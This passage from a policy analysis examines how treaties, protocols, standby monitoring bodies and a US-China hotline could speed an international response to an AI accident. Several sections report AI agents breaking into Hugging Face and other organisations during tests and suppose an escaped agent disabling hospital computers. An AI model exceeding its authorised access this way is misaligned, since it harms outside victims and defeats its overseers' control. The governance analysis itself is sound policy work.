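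Under a framework convention, states fill in the details later through protocols (Villalobos and Maas, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, 2024). A crisis protocol could use the convention's existing meetings and secretariat, but states usually have to ratify it separately. The Montreal Protocol, one of the quicker protocols, took more than fifteen months to enter into force. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, 2024) proposes swiftly adopting the convention together with protocols on the most urgent issues, including one on public safety and security, which would avoid part of this delay.

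Governments can still reject a protocol to an existing convention. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 26 years when negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. The United States had rejected the draft, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. That autumn somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Even after the attacks, the American government opposed the protocol, although the text was nearly finished.

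Maritime safety rules show how members can change a treaty without waiting for everyone to ratify. Until the 1970s, amendments to the main convention on safety at sea needed acceptance by two thirds of its members, and a series of them never took effect because governments did not get round to accepting them. Under the 1974 version, most technical amendments bind members automatically unless objections come from more than a third of members, or from a group with at least half the world's merchant shipping. This made the process much more reliable, but it is still slow. Governments responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by adopting new port and ship security rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

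The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and these take effect after as little as three months unless a majority of members disapproves. In December 2001 it adopted stricter security standards, which applied from July 2002. A government that cannot comply may tell the organisation that its rules differ and keep them. An AI treaty could shorten the objection period to two weeks for emergency changes, but governments would have to ratify the treaty first.

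The Security Council is the fastest route to rules that bind every country. Nine of its fifteen members must vote for a resolution, and none of the five permanent members may veto it. Before imposing duties, the Council normally finds a threat to international peace, which would be easier after an AI-assisted attack than after a worrying test result. The obstacle is the veto. The United States holds one, and its representative rejected any centralised international control of AI when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI addressed the Council in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

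Finally, an organisation's governing body can give its staff a new job. After the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain called a special meeting of the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 27 June they voted by 82 to 24 to let the convention's inspectors say who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, which the inspectors could not do before. No parliament had to ratify the change. Russia voted against it and has since rejected the inspectors' findings.

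Wilkinson and colleagues, who favour this route, suggest that the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. The office could collect reports and bring experts together quickly, but it could not order a company to stop training a model, because UN member states have never given it that authority.

### What international lawyers could do

Koh and Walton (2026), two American international lawyers, responded to the AI industry's warnings by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* appeared on 16 September 2026, four days after Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on pacing AI development.

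Harold Koh has some experience of working without a treaty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which issued statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, such as those against hospitals and elections. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that more than 100 leading figures in the field signed each statement and that the group also plans to address AI.

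A statement of this kind could be ready within weeks of an AI accident, since no government has to approve it. Lawyers might argue in it that a state which knows an AI system on its territory is attacking foreign computers already has a duty to act. Governments could cite the statement when demanding an explanation. But lawyers can only interpret existing duties, and no current rule of international law clearly limits how large a model a company may train.

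### What Washington and Beijing would have to approve

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree, or 67 if all 100 attend. More than nine in ten US international agreements since the Second World War have instead been executive agreements, which don't need a two-thirds vote. They rest on the president's own powers, an earlier treaty, or a law passed by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. All three kinds can bind the United States internationally.

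A US president can join some international agreements quickly, without a Senate vote, but a later president can withdraw just as unilaterally. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in September 2016, relying largely on existing law. President Trump took the United States out in November 2020, President Biden brought it back in within a month of taking office, and Trump left again in January 2026. Other governments would be reluctant to halt AI training in return for an American promise that might last one presidential term.

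An executive agreement would also be hard to use for military AI. American law bars the government from limiting the country's armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or a further act of Congress. Nobody has tested whether a large language model used by the Pentagon counts as an armament. A president who wanted a quick agreement would probably leave military systems out, and China might object to that.

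A two-thirds vote in the Senate isn't always slower than approval by both houses of Congress. In May 1972 Richard Nixon signed two agreements with the Soviet Union on the same day. Sixty-nine days later, the Senate approved the treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2. The interim agreement on offensive missiles went to both houses, which took about two months longer to approve it.

The text of some agreements is hard to obtain. Congress requires the executive branch to disclose its international agreements, but the legal publication Lawfare is suing the State Department for failing to release documentation of them. An excerpt in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Victory and a Challenge* describes a "collapse of the disclosure system". If that is right, Congress might not learn the exact terms of an emergency AI agreement until well after it took effect.

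In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and important agreements. It has fewer than 200 members and usually meets every two months, although it can hold extra sessions. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements itself. Approval takes very little time when the leadership wants a treaty. The Standing Committee ratified the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, and Xi Jinping and Barack Obama formally brought their countries into it the same day.

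Adopting a prepared agreement is a political decision, and the delay is political too. China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996 and has still not ratified it. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, expects China to see an arms control agreement on powerful AI as containment. Browne also notes that China dismissed a 2016 ruling under the Law of the Sea Convention, which it had ratified twenty years earlier, as "nothing but a scrap of paper". Ratification by both powers would make a breach easier to identify, but either could still ignore a ruling if it could bear the consequences.

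### What could parliaments approve in advance?

The most useful American model comes from nuclear trade. Congress has set by law the conditions that any agreement to share civil nuclear technology must meet, such as international safeguards. The president negotiates an agreement and sends it to Congress. If it meets the conditions, it can take effect after a waiting period unless both houses pass a resolution against it, which the president can veto. Congress could do the same for AI by specifying now which duties an agreement may contain and requiring a wait of, say, 30 days.

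Parliaments could also pass laws granting the domestic powers that any agreement would need. A government that promises to stop a training run must be able to order a company to stop, and a court may block that order if no law authorizes it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments establish crisis powers with defined triggers, subject to democratic accountability. Such a law would be useful even if no international agreement followed.

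The Senate could approve a finished treaty early and leave the president to ratify it when the crisis came. It consented to the Genocide Convention in February 1986, and the United States did not ratify until November 1988, after Congress had passed the necessary legislation. Senators would be reluctant to approve a text that still had competing wordings in brackets, so governments would have to finish it first. If negotiators made substantial changes after the accident, the president would have to seek the Senate's approval again.

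Advance approval, however carefully drafted, also cannot stop a later Congress from repealing the law or a later president from declining to use it. It still helps because opponents would have to win a vote during the emergency, when delay is least popular, instead of just keeping a bill off the agenda.

### Three states, or the two that matter most?

Drafters could avoid the weakness of a three-state treaty by requiring the United States and China to join before the treaty takes effect. It would then cover most of the industry from the start, but either government could block it by not joining.

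The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the standard example of how a strict ratification rule can keep a treaty from taking effect. Its drafters listed 44 states with nuclear power or research reactors, all of which must ratify before the treaty enters into force. Britain, China and Russia, among others, wanted to be sure of including India, Israel and Pakistan. The General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and more than 170 states have ratified it. The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 are not among them, including the United States, China, India and Russia, which ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

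Drafters can let an agreement take effect once states with a set share of the activity have joined, as the founders of the copper study group did, rather than requiring three states or 44 named ones. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States at roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 and the European Union at about 5. The table uses those figures and assumes that everyone else has the remaining 5 per cent.

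| Share of capacity that must join | Who could block the treaty alone | Could it start without China? |
|---|---|---|
| No share, any three states | Nobody | Yes |
| 20 per cent | Nobody | Yes |
| 50 per cent | The United States | Yes |
| 80 per cent | The United States | Yes, if the United States and the EU join |
| 90 per cent | The United States or China | No |

Any requirement above 25 per cent gives the United States a veto, and China gets one only above 85 per cent. The figures will change, and the parties would argue over whether an American-owned data centre in the Gulf counts as American. Still, a share can have an advantage over a list of countries, because a country that built up a large capacity later would count without an amendment.

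Requiring ratification by parties with a set share of consumption or emissions works well when the biggest states want the treaty. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It met this requirement on schedule because the United States and the European Community both joined. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries that produced 55 per cent of that group's emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach that share without Russia, and it did not take effect until 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

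The duties could also start in stages. Reporting and assistance could begin once three states have joined, since even a small group can benefit from warning one another. The limits on training could begin only when both the United States and China are members, so that neither would have to stop first. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America took a similar approach. Its conditions for entry into force depended on every state in the region and several outside it, but a state could waive them for itself, and the treaty entered into force in 1969 for those that did.

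A treaty that neither the United States nor China joins might still reach their companies. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. By the figures above, everyone outside the United States and China has only about a tenth of the computing capacity, but these countries have many customers. The condition would give companies a reason to test what they sell. It would do less about models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents, for example, had not been sold to anyone when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

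### One agreement, two timetables

Suppose officials have drafted an AI Accident Agreement that requires members to report a serious incident within 24 hours, admit a joint team of investigators and stop training similar systems for 60 days. The agreement and most of the timetable are invented, but some of the intervals come from the precedents above.

Both versions take effect thirty days after the required parties consent. In the three-state version, Congress has already passed a law like the one for nuclear trade. The other version requires the United States and China to ratify, and China waits for the Senate to act first.

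| Step | Done in advance? | Three-state version | US-and-China version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials agree most of the text | Yes | Before day 0 | Before day 0 |
| Governments choose a host, a chair and the guest list | Yes | Before day 0 | Before day 0 |
| Congress authorises a matching agreement | Yes, in the three-state version | Before day 0 | Not done |
| The accident happens | No | Day 0 | Day 0 |
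| The conference opens | No | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| States adopt and sign the agreement | No | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| Willing states apply it provisionally | No | Day 21 | Not allowed |
| The United States consents | No | Day 51 | Day 90 |
| China consents | No | Day 81 | Day 150 |
| The agreement enters into force | No | Day 51 | Day 180 |
| Both powers have binding duties | No | Day 111 | Day 180 |

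The three-state version takes effect after about seven weeks, assuming three governments can consent by signature on day 21. The United States consents 30 days after signing, when the waiting period in Congress ends. China's Standing Committee acts at its next regular session, and the agreement binds China 30 days later. If either government changes its mind, the agreement continues without it.

The other version only just makes day 180, and only if the Senate acts in 69 days, as it did in 1972. The next table replaces those 69 days with slower precedents and keeps everything else the same. The third column assumes that governments have no prepared text and need 153 days to adopt one, as they did in 1986.

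| Version and Senate precedent | In force with a prepared text | In force without one | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, no Senate vote | Day 51 | Day 183 | 72% |
| US and China; missile defence treaty, 69 days | Day 180 | Day 312 | 42% |
| US and China; New START nuclear treaty of 2010, 258 days | Day 369 | Day 501 | 26% |
| US and China; nuclear notification convention, 724 days | Day 835 | Day 967 | 14% |

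The prepared text saves the same 132 days in every row, and those days matter most when ratification is quick. If the Senate is slow, the agreement would take effect more than two years after the accident, even with a perfect draft. People who want a treaty ready for a crisis should therefore spend as much effort on the law in Congress as on the treaty's articles, which are the focus of most existing AI drafts.

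Even Day 21 is an optimistic date, because negotiators would have to settle any disputed text left in the draft and check that it fits the accident. An agreement on reporting might get through these steps, but the 60-day halt would raise all the arguments about who stops first.

A modest bilateral measure would be much faster to adopt than either version. The United States and China agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a hotline for AI emergencies. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, argues that a comprehensive global agreement could take years and that emergency safeguards may be the minimum governments can agree on.

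### Does speed remove consent?

A conference that adopts a treaty in eleven days will mostly approve what somebody wrote beforehand. Countries that did not help draft it could propose changes, but they would have little time to study the text, and others would blame them for any delay.

Critics made this complaint about the financial reforms after 2008. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, had members from only 13 countries when the crisis began. It expanded to 27 countries and territories in 2009, before agreeing on its new rules, but most of the world remained outside. Countries outside the committee could legally refuse the rules, but refusing could be expensive. Many adopted versions of them, partly because investors and foreign regulators expected it.

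Wilkinson and colleagues warn that unprepared or excluded states will have policy change imposed on them after an AI crisis. This already worries most of the world. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that African and other developing countries mostly consume advanced AI rather than produce it, yet may suffer disproportionately from fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. It calls for a strong UN role. The Toda Peace Institute argues more generally that rules are legitimate only if those expected to comply helped shape them.

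The objection applies more to some legal routes than to others. A treaty creates no duties for a state that stays out of it. Amendments that bind states unless they object by a deadline weaken consent, because a small ministry may miss the deadline. A Security Council resolution weakens consent most, because the Council's fifteen members can bind all 193 UN member states. India raised a similar objection to the nuclear test-ban treaty, whose drafters had listed India, against its will, among the states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect. India blocked consensus on the text in Geneva, and the treaty's supporters had to take it to the General Assembly.

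Powerful countries can feel excluded as well. Mail & Guardian notes that China has strategic reasons to resist rules shaped elsewhere. The Indian Express reports that twenty countries and the EU called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, and that the United States, China and India did not sign. If the signatories wrote a treaty and presented it to Beijing after an accident, Chinese officials could raise the same objection as African officials.

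Negotiations that include every country can take a very long time. A commentary on Singapore Law Watch defends the UN's Global Dialogue on AI because every country has a seat, but acknowledges that UN processes move slowly. The first UN group on cyber security met in 2004, and by 2015 the process had produced eleven voluntary norms. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview by Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the UN's discussion of autonomous weapons back to 2013. Governments still have no treaty on these weapons. They also disagree about which AI risks matter, and the gap is particularly wide between richer and poorer countries.

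The time needed for consultation is a good argument for preparing early, because governments couldn't spend an extra year on it during a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Global Dialogue could host informal talks on a draft, and LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a common agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. If a drafting group gave seats to each region now, the delay after an accident would be close to zero. The text would probably be weaker or have more brackets around wording still in dispute, since more governments would have to accept it.

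Other remedies take time after the accident. Holding an open conference instead of a meeting of a few powers might add two or three weeks. In April 2004 the Security Council held an open debate six days before it adopted a resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. About fifty governments spoke, and those outside the Council could object in public but had no vote.

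The Financial Stability Board tried consulting more countries after the original response. In 2011 it set up six regional groups to bring in about 70 non-member countries and territories. This did not slow the original response, but most of the new banking rules already existed by then.

Another option is to let a small group bring the rules into force, but have them expire after a year unless a conference of all members confirms them. This adds no delay at the start and gives the excluded states a real decision later. However, opponents could wait for the rules to expire. The expiry should probably apply only to the limits on training and not to the reporting duties, since few governments would object to being warned.

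## What would a standby AI body need before it could act?

In the faster of the two timetables above, the imaginary AI Accident Agreement takes effect on day 51, and its members must then admit a joint team of investigators. The treaty doesn't provide the team, so somebody must already have hired the investigators, found them an office and computers, and settled whether an American company may legally show its logs to a Chinese citizen. The team also needs a procedure it has tried at least once. The preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty has been doing this kind of work since 1996.

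### Thirty years of preparing for one treaty

The test-ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Its signatories set up the commission on 19 November, and the secretariat started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). (The commission uses the initials of the organisation it is preparing.) After the commission was set up, it took almost four months to open an office with some staff, even though the treaty had already defined the body's purpose.

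The treaty lists 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations detect tremors, underwater sounds or very low sounds in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 stations, and work on 13 had not started. The commission had 325 staff, about two thirds of them in verification, and a budget of $139.3 million.

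The network grew slowly. VCDNP's *Governing the Atom Brief 7 CTBTO* (2024) explains that it could start early because the commission took over some stations that governments already ran. By North Korea's second nuclear test, in May 2009, about three quarters of the network was working. The newest technology has taken longest. After 29 years, the commission had certified only 26 of the 40 planned systems for detecting radioactive noble gases, which leak from underground explosions.

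The network has nevertheless detected all six of North Korea's tests. The commission located the first, in October 2006, to within an area of 880 square kilometres. It reduced that area to 265 square kilometres for the 2009 test and 181 for the 2013 test (CTBTO 2013). According to the CTBTO's own record, 94 seismic stations registered the 2013 explosion, and member states had the data before North Korea announced the test. In September 2017, the first automatic detection used 36 stations. Governments received the data immediately and the first analysis about an hour later (CTBTO 2017).

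Seismic data show that something exploded, but gases are better evidence that it was nuclear. A station in Canada, 7,500 km away, detected them two weeks after the 2006 test. The stations had found none a month after the 2013 test, although two later did. The commission gives governments data and analysis but leaves the final judgement to them, including whether to accuse anyone.

Neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty, but both host stations. The commission certified a Chinese station in 2025, and China gave substantial technical help with a field test of inspection methods in Slovakia that year. An AI body might get similar cooperation from engineers in both countries even if their governments refused a treaty.

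However, the comparison makes AI look easier to monitor than it is. Instruments in other countries can detect an underground explosion whether or not the country responsible wants them to. A training run produces no such signal, and the victim of an escaped AI agent may see only what looks like an ordinary hacking attack. An AI body would therefore depend much more on what companies and governments chose to tell it.

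### What the commission can't do

The treaty's last resort is an on-site inspection, in which a team searches up to 1,000 square kilometres for evidence of an explosion. Only a member state can request one, and only once the treaty is in force. An executive council that doesn't exist yet would then have to approve it. In 2019 American intelligence officials said that Russia was probably carrying out very small nuclear tests. The network couldn't confirm this or rule it out. Robert Floyd, who runs the commission, writes in *Less testing was a choice* that the network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. A smaller test might escape notice, and nobody could send inspectors to look because the treaty wasn't in force.

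The commission can only rehearse inspections. From 10 October to 20 November 2026, about 250 experts practised in the Namibian desert with 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). They had about 900 square kilometres to search for planted sites. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars, perhaps US$9 million. It was only the commission's third such exercise, according to an official quoted in Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The previous one was in Jordan in 2014, so inspection staff who joined in 2015 waited eleven years for a full rehearsal. Sri Lanka had been due to host the 2026 exercise but withdrew in February 2025.

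Waiting for the treaty also weakens the commission's legal position. Of the 89 countries that host its facilities, only 50 have signed an agreement on hosting terms, and 42 of those agreements are in force. The agreements exempt the commission's equipment from taxes and customs duties, which matters because it sent 350 shipments to host countries in 2025. Some governments argue that until the treaty is in force, the network operates only provisionally, to prove that it works. Others find it hard to plan decades of upkeep for a provisional network.

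The commission's funding has also tightened. Members froze the 2026 budget at its 2025 level without allowing for inflation. By the end of 2025 they had paid about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from roughly 94 per cent a year earlier, which left a gap of around $22 million. Much of the equipment is nearing the end of its life, and the commission says it can't keep putting off replacing it.

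### Two commissions with different endings

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and its preparatory commission first met in The Hague the next month. The convention needed ratification by any 65 states and could not take effect before January 1995. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification in October 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. By then the commission had written manuals, tested equipment and trained inspectors. In May it handed the permanent organisation its staff and property, along with a list of disputes its members had failed to settle. Inspections began in June.

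The International Trade Organization never came into being. More than fifty states signed its charter in Havana in March 1948 and set up an interim commission to prepare for the organization. In December 1950 the Truman administration said it would not ask Congress again to approve the charter. By then the commission's small staff had become the secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a narrower deal that governments were applying provisionally. The commission remained the legal employer of GATT's staff into the 1990s.

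The chemical weapons body became permanent because any 65 states could bring its treaty into force, whereas the test-ban treaty still needs nine particular states to ratify it. Preparation mattered little, since the test-ban commission is at least as well equipped. A standby AI body attached to a treaty that required American and Chinese ratification could easily remain on standby for decades. Its founders could reduce that risk by letting it serve any agreement its members accept, as the trade commission did by accident. It might then run an incident line for a few governments instead of inspecting data centres. That would disappoint people who wanted a strong central body, but its staff would be available if governments changed their minds.

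A successful standby body may also make the treaty seem less necessary. Governments that have not ratified the test ban already receive the monitoring data, so they lose little by waiting. Nobody knows whether any of them would have ratified by now without the data.

### Five jobs and how long they take

The lead times in this table are rough estimates, based partly on the precedents below.

| Job | Starting after the shock | With a standby body | What takes longest |
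|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-notification line | 2 to 3 months | Hours | Laws that make companies report |
| Investigators | 6 to 12 months for a permanent team | Days | Rights of access to companies and their records |
| Model testing | 1 to 2 years | Weeks | Recruiting testers and getting access to models |
| Register of large computing sites | 4 to 12 months | Needs only updating | Finding sites that nobody declared |
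| Verification equipment | 3 to 10 years | Months to install, if it has been developed | Inventing devices that both sides trust |

A hotline between governments is the quickest part to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs on 20 June 1963 and opened it 71 days later. Those governments already knew what they wanted to say, but an AI hotline also needs information from companies, which takes much longer to get.

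Investigators don't have to be full-time staff. The UN Secretary-General keeps a list of experts who stay in their normal jobs until they are needed to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks. A team assembled under this procedure was already in Damascus, looking into earlier allegations, when the nerve gas attack of 21 August 2013 took place. It reached one of the sites five days later and reported on 16 September. The team was in Damascus by luck, but the experts, laboratories and procedures were ready. An AI list would need people who can reconstruct what an AI agent did from a company's logs. Governments would also have to promise in advance to let them in, because otherwise they would have little to work from except public statements.

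A standby body could borrow staff and computers from national institutes to test AI models. A permanent testing team would take longer to build, because the people it needs can earn far more at the companies whose models they would test.

A register of computing sites can begin as a list that owners fill in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft allows 120 days, which is probably enough for honest owners. Checking for hidden sites requires sales and electricity records covering several years, and nobody can go back and collect the records for earlier years.

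Verification equipment has the longest lead time. Inspectors would want devices that show whether chips are training a large model without revealing the model, and none is ready for use between rivals. Each side would also have to take the devices apart to make sure that they don't secretly collect information or report false results. Even with emergency funding, all this couldn't be done in a few weeks.

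After a shock, governments can quickly appoint a chair, set up an office, rent computing power and borrow staff. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had been open for only about seven months when the WannaCry ransomware struck. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute its ability to coordinate the response to its technical expertise. But although the organisation was new, it had inherited experienced people from the intelligence agency GCHQ and elsewhere.

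Governments would need to start recording what is normal before a crisis. Nuclear monitors have to distinguish radioactive gas from a weapons test from the gas that civilian plants release every day, and a project to map that background has been running since 2008. Similarly, an AI body would need to know how often AI agents exceed their permissions on an ordinary day before it could tell whether a new incident was unusual.

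The test-ban commission's annual budget, including its stations, is about $430,000 per staff member. At that rate, an AI body with 60 people would cost roughly $26 million a year. This is a rough guess, since AI testers and computers may well cost more.

### How much capacity exists now?

A standby body would most obviously rely on two institutes, one American and one British. The American one, which started as the AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the job needs closer to $100 million.

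*Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, gives a higher figure for CAISSI's budget, $15 million, and puts the British institute's at almost $90 million. On either figure, the two institutes together have less money than the test-ban commission, whose treaty isn't in force. CAISSI's yearly budget is roughly the cost of the exercise in Namibia.

The American institute's lack of authority is a bigger problem than its budget. Nobody in the federal government or the companies has to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days. In June officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By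 autumn it had lost staff, it had no permanent leader, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move there.

Moving closer to the president might give the institute more influence at home, and perhaps more money. It would also make its findings harder for foreigners to trust, because an international body would rely on people who answer to the White House for judgements about American companies.

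The British institute is better equipped. It has more than three times as many staff as the American one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed weaknesses it found in their models. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and has close links to the prime minister's office. But it has no regulatory powers either, so its access to models depends largely on companies' willingness to cooperate, and a company with something to hide might stop cooperating after an accident.

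Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving such institutes formal mandates for responding to crises, and the funding to carry them out. A mandate could, for instance, allow the institute to demand that a company hand over its logs within a day if an emergency has been declared. Neither institute appears to have this power.

The UN's technology office became a permanent part of the UN only in January 2025. It advises on policy, coordinates the UN's work on technology and supports its talks and scientific panel on AI. It could run a contact list and perhaps an expert roster for a standby body, but it currently has no testing laboratory and no right to enter a company's premises.

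### What the US–China incident line would need

The planned US–China hotline is the closest thing the two countries have to a working part of a standby body. They were due to hold talks by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). As of 17 November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

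Suppose an agent that an American company is testing escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers in Chengdu. The company has to notice before it can warn anyone. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI realised on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. A rule requiring a warning within 24 hours of the incident would not have helped.

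The company would then have to tell the US government. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills to require such reports have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadline for reporting and doesn't require them to report to a regulator. California requires reports of some serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but they go to a state office. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on a reporting system but can't compel anyone to use it.

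An official in Washington would next have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need domestic reporting systems and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. He sees an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. An agent that quietly entered the hospital's network would meet Triolo's test immediately, but might not meet Chan's until the computers stopped working. Officials would need to agree on the threshold before the first call. If it were too low, they would have to handle many reports of minor break-ins, and if it were too high, they would not be notified until the damage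 was done.

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. China has no single counterpart to CAISI. Its government has broad power over technology companies, but several ministries and agencies share that power. Lee and Hedlin write that many of the people with the most technical experience work in private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's models. The Chinese side may therefore lack officials who can interpret the information, while the American side lacks the power to get it.

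Companies and governments would also worry about revealing secrets, because a useful warning might have to describe how the agent got in, which a rival's hackers would want to know. The two sides could agree on a short form that at first omits the method and gives only the affected network, the time, the agent's known targets and a way to block it. A telephone call alone may be too slow if one country's automated defences are already counterattacking. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that such exchanges could escalate faster than people can intervene, and proposes a separate military hotline.

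### Practising before the first crisis

A hotline that people rarely use may not work when they need it. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, when tension was high after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries restored it in November 2023 but have made little use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour for decades, so they would soon know if it failed.

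Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The officials on an AI line could send each other a weekly test message and run through the hospital case twice a year. This would cost almost nothing compared with flying 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia, and would quickly show whether anyone on the other side could read a log file. Exercises reveal problems that nobody notices on paper, such as a duty officer needing three signatures before returning a call, but they don't make governments willing to act, as the EU's well-trained Battlegroups showed.

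Bodies without regular work tend to decline. The UN's weapons inspectors for Iraq kept a roster of trained experts after they left the country in 2003, but the Security Council closed the organisation in 2007. The test-ban commission has avoided decline so far, and its staff grew from 312 to 325 in 2025. One reason may be that its data have everyday uses. Twenty-two countries have agreements to use them for tsunami warnings, and scientists use them to study marine life and the climate.

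An AI standby body could also do everyday work, such as publishing statistics on incidents, comparing the institutes' testing methods, and issuing the regular updates to compute thresholds that the existing treaty drafts lack. This work would give finance ministries results to justify the funding each year, and the staff would already know the people they would have to call in an emergency.

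## Did governments take up a prepared text after the AI incidents of 2026?

In the months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, governments signed statements, promised to warn each other and called for more talks, but none appears to have taken up an existing treaty draft. This was the first chance to see whether an AI incident would lead governments to use one, although it is debatable whether the incident was serious enough to count as a crisis.

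### The break-in and the disclosures

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could attack computer systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. METR independently investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported on 26 August that about 700 agents had taken part.

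The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first short report on 21 September, using the break-in as its main example. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, on three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a system with the wrong goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had occurred together in a real system that summer. The panel warned that although people had eventually stopped this attack, they might not be able to control AI agents reliably in future.

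### What governments did

The table counts days from 11 July.

| Day | Date | Response | New binding duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the EU call for testing, incident reporting and perhaps a new institution | No |
| 76 | 25 September | The United States and China announce an incident channel and a dialogue | No |
| 80 | 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | No |
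| 122 | 10 November | The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes plans for the dialogue and the channel | No |
| 131 | 19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | No |
| 135 | 23 November | The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asks for a multilateral framework within a year | No |

Finland and Norway led the first response. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Convening states at a threshold resembles the trigger in a conditional treaty, but the statement doesn't define any thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders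 call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. More than 30 countries later backed it.

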